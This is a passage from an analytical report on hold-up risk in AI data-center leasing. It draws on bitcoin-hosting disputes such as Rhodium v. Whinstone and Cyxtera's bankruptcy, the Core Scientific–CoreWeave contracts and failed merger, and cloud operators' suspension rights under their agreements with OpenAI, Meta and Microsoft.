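Rhodium went back to the trial court, and after a hearing on December 5 the judge ordered Whinstone to restore the power. The machines were therefore probably off for at least a week. In January 2024, while that order was still in force, Whinstone cut the power again after a leak of cooling fluid. An emergency arbitrator heard two days of evidence and ordered Whinstone to restore power and access to the site.

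In March an appeals court threw out the trial judge's order because it did not describe the forbidden acts in enough detail. The arbitrator then confirmed that the order still applied until the appeals court's decision took formal effect, in June at the earliest. An AI tenant in the same position would want an order that explicitly covered the breakers, cooling and doors.

Whinstone sent a second termination notice in April 2024. In August, Rhodium's companies filed for bankruptcy and asked to keep all 25 of their contracts with Whinstone. A company in bankruptcy cannot keep a contract that has already ended, so the outcome depended on whether either notice had taken effect.

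On December 16, 2024, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled that neither the alleged debt nor the leaks justified ending the contract. Whinstone had calculated its revenue share as if the Rhodium companies that owed it owned all of the mining operations, but outside investors owned a large part. Whinstone's expert conceded that under Rhodium's method the debt was less than $200,000, and Rhodium had overpaid by $1.5 million in 2021. The court held that a notice demanding the wrong amount does not end a contract. Rhodium had also paid to clean up the leaks, and Whinstone's operations manager had written that stopping production after every spill was unreasonable.

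The court ruled on termination and did not decide whether each power cut was a breach. More than a year passed after the first cut before a judge found that Whinstone had been wrong about the debt that led to it. Whinstone's control of the power supply had an immediate effect, but the emergency orders limited how long it could use that control.

In April 2025, Riot Platforms (2025) announced that it had paid Rhodium $185 million to give up its contracts, which had five years and nine months left, along with its machines and other property at the site. The payment consisted of $129.9 million in cash, $49 million in Riot stock and the return of Rhodium's deposit. Rhodium had three days to leave. If the $33 gap had lasted for the rest of the term, the cheap power alone would have been worth about $208 million to Rhodium, so by that estimate Riot paid close to the full value of the contracts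 it had tried to terminate.

SBI Crypto, another Rockdale customer, sued Whinstone in 2023 over a hosting agreement that had ended in 2021, alleging that Whinstone brought SBI's machines online late and damaged them. It sought more than $175 million in lost profits and over $50 million for equipment. The judge barred SBI from including the later rise in the bitcoin price in its damages, and in February 2026, a week into the trial, Riot settled for $20 million, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Settles SBI Crypto’s Bitcoin Mining Hosting Dispute for $20M* (2026).

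### Hosts that kept or used the machines

Some smaller hosts have done more than cut the power. Hosting Source, in central Washington, reduced the electricity to Block Mining's machines, stopped the company from monitoring them remotely and locked the building. It then kept the machines running and took the bitcoin they mined, according to McDermott Will & Schulte, the law firm that represented Block Mining.

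Hosting Source could redirect its customer's machines because mining hardware is simple. Every machine does the same calculation, and anyone who can change a machine's settings can send its proceeds to a different account. An AI server is harder to take over without the tenant's passwords.

Block Mining sued Hosting Source in March 2024 and asked for emergency access to its machines. The judge refused because money could make up for the loss and Block Mining had not shown that it would go out of business, according to Internet Cases' *Bitcoin miner denied injunction against colocation service provider accused of removing rigs*. Block Mining later won without a trial. Hosting Source argued that the contract capped its liability at a few months of fees, but the judge held that Block Mining could recover the market value of the withheld bitcoin.

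In Midland, Pennsylvania, the customer got help sooner. A Delaware judge ordered the host, Mawson, in March 2025 to stop using more than 20,000 machines or blocking access to them. The dispute was supposedly over a $17,000 interest fee and the customer's plans to leave, according to Law360's *Host Co. Can’t Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025). The fee was less than a dollar per machine, so the plans to leave probably mattered more.

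A customer can win its case against a host and still not have its machines. HBTPower put more than $14 million into a mine in eastern Kentucky and shipped over 4,000 machines there before the host, Mohawk Energy, ejected it. An arbitrator awarded HBTPower $51.5 million, according to DLA Piper (2026), which represented HBTPower. In May 2026, HBTPower was still asking a federal court to confirm the award and give it possession of its property at the site.

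These cases suggest that an AI tenant could not count on an emergency court order. It would have a better argument than Block Mining if an outage also cut off its own customers, because losing customers is harder to measure in bitcoin or dollars. But if the tenant were a large company that could survive the outage, a judge might again say that it can sue for the money later.

### Cyxtera and the customers in the middle

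Cyxtera was a retail colocation company with more than 2,300 customers. It operated in over 60 data centers, many of which it rented from other companies, and filed for bankruptcy in New Jersey in June 2023. Its customers had contracts with Cyxtera but generally none with the owners of the buildings. Unlike Celsius and Rhodium, they faced the risk that their supplier would give up the building they were in.

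After filing for bankruptcy, Cyxtera planned to close its Amsterdam data center and reject the lease from September 6, 2023. Customers had to move to another Cyxtera site by August 31, according to DCD's *Cyxtera rejects leases in Washington and Amsterdam*. That deadline was less than three months after the filing. Cyxtera scheduled a similar exit two days earlier from a building in Elk Grove, Illinois, owned by the data center company Stack, according to DCD's *Cyxtera rejects lease at Stack owned data center in the Elk Grove*.

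Section 365(h) would have been little help to these customers, even if their contracts counted as leases, because it protects a tenant whose own landlord rejects the tenant's lease. Cyxtera rejected its lease with the property's owner, which left it with no space to provide to customers. An owner can usually require customers to leave in this situation unless it has signed a non-disturbance agreement, a promise to let them stay.

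Most of Cyxtera's business survived because it found a buyer. An affiliate of the infrastructure investor Brookfield bought nearly all of the company's assets for $775 million in a sale that closed on January 12, 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Cyxtera Technologies emerges from chapter 11*. Brookfield also arranged to buy the real estate under seven of the American data centers. At those sites, this put the building and the colocation business under one owner and removed the risk that a landlord would take the space back.

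Digital Realty, which owned several of the buildings, instead agreed to pay $55 million to buy out Cyxtera's leases at three data centers in Singapore and Frankfurt, Weil (2023) reported. Cyxtera was to leave those sites and three American ones during 2024, and customers were promised a "seamless transition," according to Converge Digest's *Brookfield to acquire Cyxtera for 775 million*. When space was scarce, the owner was willing to pay to take it back, and the customers' machines were worth keeping as a source of income.

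A neocloud that rents a building and sells computing to an AI developer is in the same position as Cyxtera was. If it went bankrupt and rejected its lease, the developer would have no contract with the landlord. The landlord would probably want to keep the developer as a paying customer, but the neocloud or its lenders would still own the chips, so the landlord would need a deal with them too. A neocloud with a single 168 MW site also could not offer the developer racks in another building, as Cyxtera could for its Amsterdam customers.

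### How far bitcoin hosting predicts AI leasing

The two largest disputes began with the price of electricity. Core Scientific and Whinstone each complained of losing money by serving their customer, and Riot put its gross loss on the Rhodium contracts at about $15 million for 2024. AI tenants usually pay for electricity on top of the rent, as CoreWeave does at Ellendale, so the landlord doesn't lose money when power prices rise. If market rents rise, the landlord earns less than it could but still makes money from the tenant. A sudden shutoff is therefore much less likely.

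The landlord of an AI site also has more income to lose. Core Scientific expected to earn about $2 million a month from the space Celsius used, or roughly $0.2 million per MW a year. AI rents per MW at Barber Lake and Ellendale are about nine times that. The landlord's lenders depend on this rent and would object to anything that put it at risk. Some AI leases give a third party the right to step in after a default, which gives the landlord an alternative to removing the tenant.

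But the length of AI leases makes them riskier. Whinstone first cut Rhodium's power less than three and a half years into ten-year contracts. Riot's Rockdale lease with Anthropic runs until June 2048, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*.

Moving would be harder for an AI tenant than it was for Celsius, which only had to unplug its machines and ship them. Rhodium is the closer comparison because it had liquid cooling, a long contract and a large investment in the site. Its restructuring officer expected a move to be slow and expensive. Under hold-up theory, customers in that position are the most exposed to threats, and Whinstone cut Rhodium off twice. Its experience is the best reason to take the mining cases seriously as evidence about AI data centers, even though mining is a rougher industry.

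Reputation seems to have restrained Riot less than the theory would predict. By February 2026 it had leased the chipmaker AMD 25 MW of critical IT load at Rockdale, which AMD can expand to 200 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on Rockdale Land Acquisition* (2026). Anthropic later signed with Riot too, and Core Scientific became a major landlord to CoreWeave. These tenants may have seen little connection between how a host treated a miner with an unprofitable contract and how it would treat them, or they may have negotiated stronger leases. They may also have had few alternatives, because so little powered space was available.

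A landlord can also recover capacity by buying out a tenant, as Riot did with Rhodium. Riot paid about $1.5 million for each of Rhodium's 125 MW, while Anthropic's rent averages $2.4 million a year per megawatt of critical load. Even if only 69 percent of Rhodium's power could reach AI chips, as at Barber Lake, Riot paid less for that capacity than it would earn from one year of rent at Anthropic's rate. Construction would cost much more than the buyout. A landlord with a better offer can afford to buy out a miner. Buying out an AI tenant that already pays close to the market rent would be far more expensive, and the tenant could refuse.

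## Core Scientific and CoreWeave

Core Scientific emerged from bankruptcy on January 23, 2024, a year after it switched off Celsius's machines. That June it signed its first 12-year contracts with CoreWeave, and by November 2026 CoreWeave was renting every megawatt that Core Scientific billed to AI customers. Between those dates, CoreWeave paid for most of the construction and tried twice to buy the company. The second attempt led Core Scientific to publish detailed forecasts that can be used to estimate what each company would lose if the other failed to meet its commitments.

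### Twelve-year contracts and a rejected offer

On June 3, 2024, Core Scientific announced that it would house 200 MW of CoreWeave's chips for 12 years. Core Scientific (2024) expected the contracts to bring in more than $3.5 billion, or about $1.46 million per MW a year.

CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific on the same day for $5.75 a share in cash. Data Center Dynamics put the offer at around $1 billion. The price was 55 percent above the shares' average of $3.70 before the contracts, but the board rejected it as far too low.

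CoreWeave's contracts included options on further capacity, which it exercised on June 25, August 6 and October 22, 2024. In February 2025 the companies added 70 MW at Denton, Texas, bringing the total to about 590 MW. Bisnow reports 840 MW, which appears to be the gross capacity. If so, about 70 percent of the power reaches the computers, similar to the share at Barber Lake.

The options gave CoreWeave some control over how Core Scientific used its electricity. Each time CoreWeave exercised one, Core Scientific had to set aside more of its mining capacity for AI, even if another tenant would have paid more. In a merger presentation filed with the SEC, Core Scientific (2025) forecast about $850 million a year from these contracts once all the halls were open. That is $1.44 million per MW a year, or $120 per kilowatt a month, almost the same rate as in June 2024. Barber Lake and Ellendale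 rent for more, at about $1.8 million per MW a year.

### Who paid for construction

CoreWeave's rent looks low partly because CoreWeave paid for much of the plant. Under the original contracts, which cover about 500 MW, it advances up to $1.5 million per MW of Core Scientific's building costs, or roughly $750 million in total. Core Scientific repays this through credits of up to half of each month's fees. CoreWeave buys the rest of the equipment directly and provides it for use in the buildings.

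CoreWeave pays $120,000 a month per megawatt, so the credit can be at most $60,000. Repaying $1.5 million at that rate takes 25 months, so Core Scientific may receive only half of the rent in cash for about the first two years.

For the extra 70 MW at Denton, by contrast, Core Scientific has to spend $104 million of its own money on the building and its power supply, again about $1.5 million per MW, and CoreWeave gets no credit.

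The equipment CoreWeave has bought directly probably cost far more than its advances. Core Scientific expected to spend $11.9 million per MW on future sites where the tenant did not contribute, about eight times as much as at CoreWeave's sites. If the converted mines needed similar equipment, CoreWeave has supplied about $10 million per MW, or $5 billion across 500 MW. The figure may be lower because the mines already had substations. In the last quarter of 2025, CoreWeave funded $226.2 million of the $279.2 million Core Scientific spent on capital projects.

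Core Scientific's deal with CoreWeave is an unusual mix of two standard arrangements. CoreWeave pays for most of the fit-out, as a tenant does in a powered shell, but Core Scientific's staff run the power and cooling, as in turnkey colocation. CoreWeave has therefore spent billions of dollars on equipment that its landlord operates in its own buildings. Pumps and switchgear are much harder to move than servers. If CoreWeave had to leave, Core Scientific might end up with finished data centers it had paid little for, depending on who keeps the equipment under the contracts.

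CoreWeave's advances are also at risk if Core Scientific, its landlord, fails. On June 30, 2026, Core Scientific had $654 million of deferred revenue, which is money received for services it still has to provide (Core Scientific, 2026). Most of it presumably came from CoreWeave. If Core Scientific went bankrupt again and rejected the contracts, CoreWeave might have to recover its share by withholding rent, which would work only if it could stay in the halls.

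### The failed merger

In early June 2025, CoreWeave made a new offer, this time in its own shares. It first offered 0.092 of a CoreWeave share for each Core Scientific share, then raised this to 0.1235 by June 27 and called that offer final. The companies announced the merger on July 7, at a value of about $9 billion. CoreWeave's own leases had helped raise the price. A bank estimated that they made up between half and 72 percent of Core Scientific's value. Its estimates included about $1 billion for a possible five-year extension.

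Core Scientific's board recommended the deal. It expected the company's other sites to cost $7.3 billion to develop over eight years, and financing to be expensive or unavailable unless tenants had already signed. It argued that new tenants would be hard to find because most preferred larger developers and few neoclouds had good credit.

The board also said nobody else had bid because CoreWeave already held long leases on about 65 percent of Core Scientific's 1.3 gigawatts (GW), which would have left another cloud company little room for its own chips. The size of those leases kept CoreWeave's competitors from buying the company, much as a long clause in the Ellendale lease keeps them from buying that building.

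The exchange ratio was fixed, so the offer lost value whenever CoreWeave's shares fell. Just before the vote on October 30, 2025, CoreWeave's shares traded at about $140, which made the offer worth about $17.30 per Core Scientific share. That was 17 percent less than the market price of nearly $20.80. Proxy advisers, which tell investors how they should vote, had said that the bid undervalued the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote (3)* (2025). The merger didn't get the required majority of all outstanding shares, and Core Scientific ended the agreement the same day.

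The shareholders seem to have chosen well. On November 6, 2026, Core Scientific closed at $11.76 and CoreWeave at $46.40 (Ehsan, 2026, *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining as It Now Makes About 92%*). At CoreWeave's price, 0.1235 of a share was worth $5.73, two cents less than the cash offer the board had rejected in 2024. The comparison is approximate, since a merged company might have had a different share price.

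### The late buildings at Denton

Eleven days after the vote, CoreWeave lowered its forecast for 2025 revenue from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed a data center developer that had fallen behind schedule. CoreWeave would not name the developer, but Bisnow reported that several analysts believed it was Core Scientific.

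The following month, The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) summarized a Wall Street Journal report on the Denton campus, where Core Scientific was building 260 MW that CoreWeave planned to lease to OpenAI. Contractors had lost about 60 days over the summer because heavy rain and wind kept them from pouring concrete. The completion date slipped by several months.

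CoreWeave played down the problem. Intrator said that it affected one of 32 data centers and that the customer had agreed to a later delivery without reducing the contract's value, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race* adds that the customer agreed to a later end date, so CoreWeave could expect to collect the same revenue later.

The effect on CoreWeave's spending was larger. Asianet Newsable reported that the company cut its planned 2025 capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion and attributed most of the cut to the delay. At the $13–17 million per MW implied by Kohli and colleagues, the chips and servers for 260 MW would cost $3.4–4.4 billion, about half of the cut. Either the hardware cost more than that or the delay also affected sites other than Denton.

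The construction delay deprived CoreWeave and its customer of months of computing without Core Scientific having to cut any power. Core Scientific had no obvious reason to want the delay, because it was losing rent too. A tenant with a contract for a future building depends on the landlord's competence and its contractors' luck, and a court order can't stop rain from delaying the concrete work. CoreWeave was protected mainly by its customer's willingness to wait.

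### What an outage would cost each company

By early November 2026, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 485 MW at five campuses, Ehsan reports. It was testing about 100 MW more before handing it over, and the remaining work at Dalton, Georgia, was due by early 2027. The 485 MW brings in more than $700 million a year. In the third quarter, AI colocation accounted for $215.4 million of Core Scientific's $232.9 million in revenue, or 92 percent, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

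CoreWeave's revenue, which it would lose in an outage, is roughly $10 million per MW a year, about seven times the rent. In the third quarter of 2025 it took in $1.4 billion while its active power rose by 120 MW to 590 MW, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Active power averaged about 530 MW, so annualized revenue was $10.6 million per MW. This is a company-wide average, but Microsoft's $9.7 billion, five-year contract with the bitcoin miner IREN for 200 MW gives a similar figure, $9.7 million per MW a year.

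The table assumes that CoreWeave neither earns revenue nor pays rent while the halls are down. Its contracts with Core Scientific may give it credits for only part of the rent, in which case Core Scientific would lose less and CoreWeave more.

| | Core Scientific | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 1 MW for a year | $1.44 million in rent | About $10 million in cloud revenue |
| Loss from a one-day outage of 100 MW | About $0.4 million | About $2.7 million |
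| Loss from a 30-day outage of 485 MW | About $57 million | About $400 million |
| The 30-day loss as a share of one quarter's revenue | 25 percent | 11 percent |

CoreWeave would lose more money than Core Scientific in any outage, so it would rather pay somewhat higher rent than have its chips shut off. That makes a hold-up tempting for Core Scientific. A 20 percent rent increase would cost CoreWeave an extra $170 million a year on the full 590 MW, about as much revenue as it would lose if 485 MW were down for 13 days.

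Relative to its size, though, Core Scientific would suffer more, because it had no other paying AI tenant. CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Core Scientific collected $215.4 million that quarter, equal to about 6 percent of CoreWeave's revenue. Its 590 MW made up 16 percent of the 3.7 GW that CoreWeave had under contract, down from about 20 percent a year earlier.

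Debt makes the imbalance worse for the landlord. Core Scientific's long-term debt rose from $1.06 billion at the end of 2025 to about $4.3 billion in June 2026. At an assumed rate of 7 percent, interest would be about $300 million a year, more than 40 percent of what CoreWeave was paying in November. Crypto mining could not cover that. In the second quarter, Core Scientific's mining for its own account brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million, and the company expects to close the mining business by the end of 2026. If Core Scientific shut down CoreWeave's data centers, it would soon be in a dispute with its lenders as well as its tenant.

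By the same figures, if all 260 MW at Denton had been due on one day and arrived 60 days late, the delay would have deferred about $430 million of revenue for CoreWeave and about $62 million of rent for Core Scientific. CoreWeave lowered the midpoint of its forecast by only $150 million, presumably because the halls were to open in stages and some of the delay fell in 2026.

### Why CoreWeave wanted to own its landlord

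Hold-up theory predicts that a company in CoreWeave's position might buy its landlord, as General Motors bought Fisher Body. CoreWeave had billions of dollars of equipment in Core Scientific's halls and stood to lose seven dollars of revenue for every dollar of rent. According to the merger presentation, the deal would also bring "greater control over a critical power footprint" and more control over delivery dates and designs.

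The history fits this explanation less well. After Core Scientific refused its first offer, CoreWeave increased the capacity it was renting from 200 MW to about 500 MW in less than five months. A tenant that was seriously worried about its landlord would have looked elsewhere first, although it may not have found anything. The contracts also fixed the rent into 2037, which left Core Scientific few lawful ways to raise it. The Denton delay cannot have prompted CoreWeave's second bid, because the company made that bid before most of that summer's rain.

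The presentation gives much more space to the financial benefits and quantifies them. A merger would have eliminated about $10 billion of future lease payments and saved more than $500 million a year by the end of 2027. These figures exaggerate the gain, because CoreWeave would have paid for the buildings with 8.9 percent of the merged company, and Core Scientific's shareholders would have given up the rent that CoreWeave saved. Together, the two groups of shareholders would have saved only through lower overheads and cheaper borrowing.

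If owning the buildings had let the merged company borrow the $7.3 billion for future sites at an interest rate two percentage points lower, it would have saved about $146 million a year. Interest rates mattered to CoreWeave, whose interest bill reached $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly a quarter of its revenue.

Another attraction of buying Core Scientific was the power that CoreWeave did not already rent. About 35 percent of Core Scientific's 1.3 GW, or roughly 450 MW, was outside CoreWeave's leases, so only Core Scientific could decide who would get it. In Grossman and Hart's theory, that power to decide is a residual right. A tenant cannot get it through more secure leases on its own halls, and has to take an option on the spare capacity or buy the owner.

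Cheaper finance and spare power together explain the bid better than fear of a shutdown does. The main caveat is that Core Scientific was using the presentation to persuade its shareholders to approve the deal, so it was unlikely to tell them that its largest customer feared being exploited by it. CoreWeave may also have been worried about late buildings rather than threats, which would be a milder form of the hold-up explanation. After the vote, Intrator said CoreWeave still wanted to develop more of its own data centers, according to Bisnow. That would give it control of the construction schedule, but it would also have to find the money and grid connections itself.

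### Who answers for the equipment

The two companies have also disagreed about who is responsible for machines that CoreWeave owns and Core Scientific houses. Malikie Innovations, a patent owner, sued Core Scientific over cryptography patents in a case about bitcoin mining. On March 27, 2026, Core Scientific filed a third-party complaint in a federal court in East Texas to bring CoreWeave into the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Points to CoreWeave in Patent Suit (Correct)* (2026) reports that Core Scientific argues the case involves equipment CoreWeave placed in its facilities. Core Scientific wants CoreWeave to be liable if the court finds that Core Scientific infringed two of the patents.

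Core Scientific argues that it merely lets CoreWeave use the space. This is a sensible defense for a landlord, because a company infringes a US patent by making, using or selling the invention without permission, and CoreWeave decides what its machines do. The defense is also consistent with the accounting test for control. But Malikie sued Core Scientific, which owns the buildings and has to defend itself until a court accepts that someone else should pay.

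A patent suit could stop computing as well as cost money, because a court can order an infringer to stop using an invention. American courts seldom issue such orders for a patent owner that doesn't make competing products, so damages are much more likely here. A tenant would still want its contract to specify who defends such a claim. Otherwise a landlord could settle by promising to remove equipment it doesn't own.

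The description of CoreWeave as a user of space may also matter outside the patent case. Core Scientific refers to "12-year lease" agreements in its merger presentation, calls them colocation service agreements in its results, and records most of the payments as license fees in its accounts. In property law, a license is permission to use a place and usually gives the holder weaker rights than a lease. If Core Scientific went bankrupt again, a creditor might argue that CoreWeave had only licenses and so had no right to stay under section 365(h). CoreWeave, which has billions of dollars at stake, could reply that it has whole halls to itself and paid to equip them.

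### AMD as a second tenant

In July 2026, Core Scientific announced 15-year agreements with the chipmaker AMD for about 530 MW at five sites. AMD is to pay more than $14 billion in base rent, or about $1.76 million per MW a year. ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026) lists the sites as Pecos, Texas (185 MW); Dalton, Georgia (120 MW); Hunt County, Texas (110 MW); Muskogee, Oklahoma (82 MW); and Auburn, Alabama (32 MW). AMD plans to install its own Instinct AI chips. The first halls, in Pecos and Auburn, are due in the first half of 2027 and the last by the end of 2028.

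If the merger had gone through, CoreWeave would probably have acquired four of the five sites in the deal, with about 420 MW for AMD, and could have decided who used them. Core Scientific completed its purchase of the fifth site, in Hunt County, only in 2026. CoreWeave would have been an unlikely landlord for AMD because it has close ties to Nvidia, a rival chipmaker.

Once all the halls are open, Core Scientific will be much less dependent on CoreWeave. AMD's rent should average about $930 million a year, compared with CoreWeave's $850 million. If CoreWeave stopped paying, Core Scientific would lose just under half of its AI rent instead of all of it. It could therefore hold out longer in a dispute and more credibly threaten to end CoreWeave's contracts.

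Core Scientific can also use AMD's rent to estimate what it could charge if CoreWeave left. At AMD's rate, CoreWeave's 590 MW would bring in about $190 million more each year. But Core Scientific would lose about $71 million in rent for each month the portfolio sat empty, so a vacancy of less than three months would cancel a year of the gain. If it took a year to find tenants and prepare the halls, Core Scientific would need about four and a half years at the higher rent to break even. Damages for a wrongful eviction would add to the loss. Core Scientific would have more reason to replace CoreWeave at the $2.4 million per MW that Anthropic is paying Riot, which would add more than $560 million a year.

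AMD's arrival could also strengthen Core Scientific in a smaller way at sites that AMD shares with CoreWeave, such as Dalton, where both are to have halls. If the utility approves more power there, or asks the site to shed part of its load, Core Scientific chooses which tenant gains or loses power first, unless the contracts specify this. A sole tenant has much less to fear from such decisions because the landlord has no other tenant to favor.

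For the next year or two, however, Core Scientific is probably in a weaker position than it was before the deal. AMD's halls bring in no income until they open, and Core Scientific has to build them. At the $11.9 million per MW that it forecast for such sites, 530 MW would cost about $6.3 billion, though AMD may contribute and some of the money is already in hand. Core Scientific raised nearly $4.3 billion of debt in the first half of 2026 and used $1 billion of it to repay earlier borrowing. Until the first AMD halls open, CoreWeave's rent is almost the only income it can show its lenders. A dispute with CoreWeave would therefore hurt it most while it is building the halls that would let it do without CoreWeave.

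AMD can also buy up to 30 million shares of its landlord, Core Scientific, at the market price if it meets certain conditions, according to ServerNews. That is about 9 percent of the shares outstanding in June 2026, enough to give AMD significant influence over a future takeover vote but far too few to let it decide who uses CoreWeave's halls.

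## Who decides what runs on the chips

Core Scientific's staff could switch off CoreWeave's servers at Denton, but only CoreWeave, the cloud operator that administers them, could easily give them to another customer. A cloud operator's contracts determine when it may lawfully move capacity between customers, and they vary widely. CoreWeave can suspend a small customer largely on its own judgment, but it has given up most of its rights to suspend OpenAI.

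### How a cloud operator moves capacity

A cloud operator's management software tracks which servers work, which are free and which customer has the others (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). The operator often divides a server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, so that several customers can share it without seeing one another's data. A company that trains large models normally rents whole servers. It may rent them as "bare metal", which means it installs and runs all the software itself. Even then, the operator keeps control of the network.

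Control of the network matters because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data to train one model. The operator could reassign a bare-metal cluster without the customer's passwords. It would cancel the customer's access, disconnect the servers from the customer's network, erase the disks, install new software and connect the servers to another customer's network. It could do most of this remotely. The original customer would lose any work it had not saved elsewhere.

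A landlord with the keys to the hall could in theory reset the servers too. It would need engineers who understood the cluster and a way past the passwords that protect the servers' built-in software. It would also be taking the tenant's property, which a court is likely to treat more harshly than a power cut.

The end customer can also redirect computing, but only among its own uses. Once CoreWeave assigns a cluster to OpenAI, OpenAI decides how much of it to use for training new models and how much for answering ChatGPT users, and it can change the split overnight without asking anyone.

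### What the landlord and the cloud operator can see

A facility operator measures the electricity each hall uses and the heat the cooling system removes. It knows when trucks deliver servers, and its guards know who visits. At Ellendale, CoreWeave orders its outside network connections through the landlord, so the landlord also knows which carriers serve the building. From this information, an operator can estimate how many chips a hall contains and whether they are busy.

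A landlord may also be able to guess what kind of work its tenants are doing. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, using measurements from inside the servers. Other researchers achieved similar accuracy on various kinds of large-scale computing, in some cases from power measurements alone. But the researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and a landlord's meter may combine the power use of many customers. A steady load that lasts for weeks suggests training, and one that rises and falls with the working day suggests a service with human users, but neither pattern identifies the user or the model.

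The cloud operator knows much more than the landlord, including the customer's name and payment details, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use. It can measure traffic between servers and often how hard each chip is working. But according to Heim and colleagues, it typically cannot inspect the customer's code or training data. It might know that a customer had kept 10,000 chips busy for two months without knowing whether the result was a chatbot or a model for designing proteins. The operator also can't restore the power if the landlord turns it off.

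### When a cloud operator may suspend a customer

Customers have the weakest protection under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022), which apply to anyone who opens an account. A customer can reserve chips for a fixed period, but CoreWeave may immediately suspend its use of them and cancel the order if the customer materially violates the terms. CoreWeave may also read the customer's information if it reasonably believes this is necessary to enforce the terms. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lets the company decide which uses are prohibited, including uses the policy doesn't describe. If CoreWeave invented a violation, a court might reject it, but the customer would be without its chips until the court ruled.

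Large customers negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave temporarily limit service at its "sole discretion", but only for emergency maintenance, the security of its systems or a government demand. CoreWeave has room to interpret what counts as a security problem, but the clause does not let it take chips away because another customer has offered more money.

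OpenAI got much stronger protection in the *Master Services Agreement* it signed with CoreWeave in May 2025. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only for reasons listed in the contract. The main ones are a legal order that expressly requires suspension, a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave, an outage both companies agreed to, an event outside CoreWeave's control, and an undisputed bill that OpenAI hasn't paid after notice. If law enforcement or a court orders a suspension, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help in challenging the order, where the law allows.

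CoreWeave has given up the right to end the contract if OpenAI uses the chips unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy. Its only remedy is to make OpenAI cover certain claims that others bring against CoreWeave as a result. CoreWeave could cut off a small customer's access to its chips on the day it discovered the same conduct.

The OpenAI contract also affects who bears the risk if the landlord cuts the power. CoreWeave is not liable for an electrical outage that it did not cause through negligence and could not reasonably control or work around. If Core Scientific deliberately cut power to a hall serving OpenAI, CoreWeave would probably rely on this clause. OpenAI would stop paying for the missing service, and after 30 consecutive days it could terminate the affected order. It might get no damages from CoreWeave, and it has no contract with the landlord to sue under. OpenAI could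 reply that CoreWeave chose the landlord and is responsible for its subcontractors, but the public copy of the contract omits the list of approved subcontractors.

### Reserved chips and resale

Both large contracts define reserved capacity as "exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". CoreWeave therefore can't rent OpenAI's idle chips to another company. The definition doesn't refer to particular machines, though, and CoreWeave may move OpenAI to equivalent hardware with the same capacity if this doesn't delay the service or make it worse.

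CoreWeave may give reserved servers to a new customer if the original customer seriously breaches its contract. Under the Meta contract, it can do so if Meta fails to correct the breach in time. Meta would still owe the fees for the rest of the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earned from the servers. With OpenAI, CoreWeave first has to terminate the contract, keep serving OpenAI through a transition period and remove OpenAI's data. The length of that period and the conditions that apply if OpenAI has stopped paying are not public. The transition gives OpenAI time to move its work, which a tenant facing a sudden power cut does not have.

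None of these promises physically prevents a reassignment. CoreWeave's engineers could take OpenAI's servers away tomorrow, though OpenAI would notice within minutes and go to court. The contract caps damages and bars claims for lost revenue, except in cases of "willful misconduct". Taking the chips for a better-paying customer might not qualify, even though it sounds like willful misconduct. The contract is under New York law, and in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court held that a similar exception did not cover a company that broke a contract out of financial self-interest. CoreWeave could argue that the cap still applied, so OpenAI would be wise to ask for an emergency order to get the chips back rather than count on damages.

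OpenAI can use the chips to serve its own customers, but it can't rent out CoreWeave's service unless CoreWeave agrees. Meta needs written approval to rent it out. The *Compute Services Agreement* of Voltage Park, another neocloud, limits customers to their own "internal business purposes" and bars them from sublicensing or transferring their access. An AI developer with spare reserved chips therefore can't freely pass them on to another developer. CoreWeave has more freedom at its Ellendale site than it gives OpenAI and Meta, because it may host customers there without asking its landlord.

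CoreWeave also has an advantage over its landlords in choosing a buyer. The Ellendale lease has a long clause to keep CoreWeave's competitors from buying the building, but the public copy of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has no comparable list of unacceptable buyers. OpenAI and CoreWeave can each transfer the whole contract in a merger without the other's consent. The next sentence is missing from the public copy, but the one after it bars the customer from unreasonably withholding consent to a change of control, so OpenAI seems to have some say. It is unclear whether OpenAI could stop a rival AI developer from buying CoreWeave and becoming the administrator of its chips.

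### IREN and Microsoft

IREN, which also began as a bitcoin miner, owns both the site and the chips. According to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025), a subsidiary agreed on November 2, 2025, to provide Microsoft with dedicated Nvidia GB300 chips in four buildings at Childress, Texas, with about 200 MW of IT load in total. The contract is worth about $9.7 billion and lasts five years on average. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reported that by August 2026 IREN had delivered the first building, with 50 MW, and expected to deliver the others later that year.

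The subsidiary is buying the chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, or $29 million per MW. That is roughly twice what Kohli and colleagues' figures imply, so a landlord that evicted a tenant and installed new chips itself might need far more money than those figures suggest.

IREN can both cut off Microsoft's chips and give them to another customer. There is no separate landlord or cloud operator, so Microsoft depends on IREN for the building, the cooling and the machines. Microsoft's main protection is its contract, which includes service commitments and credits for delays. Microsoft can also terminate the contract if IREN misses the agreed delivery dates and does not fix the delay in time.

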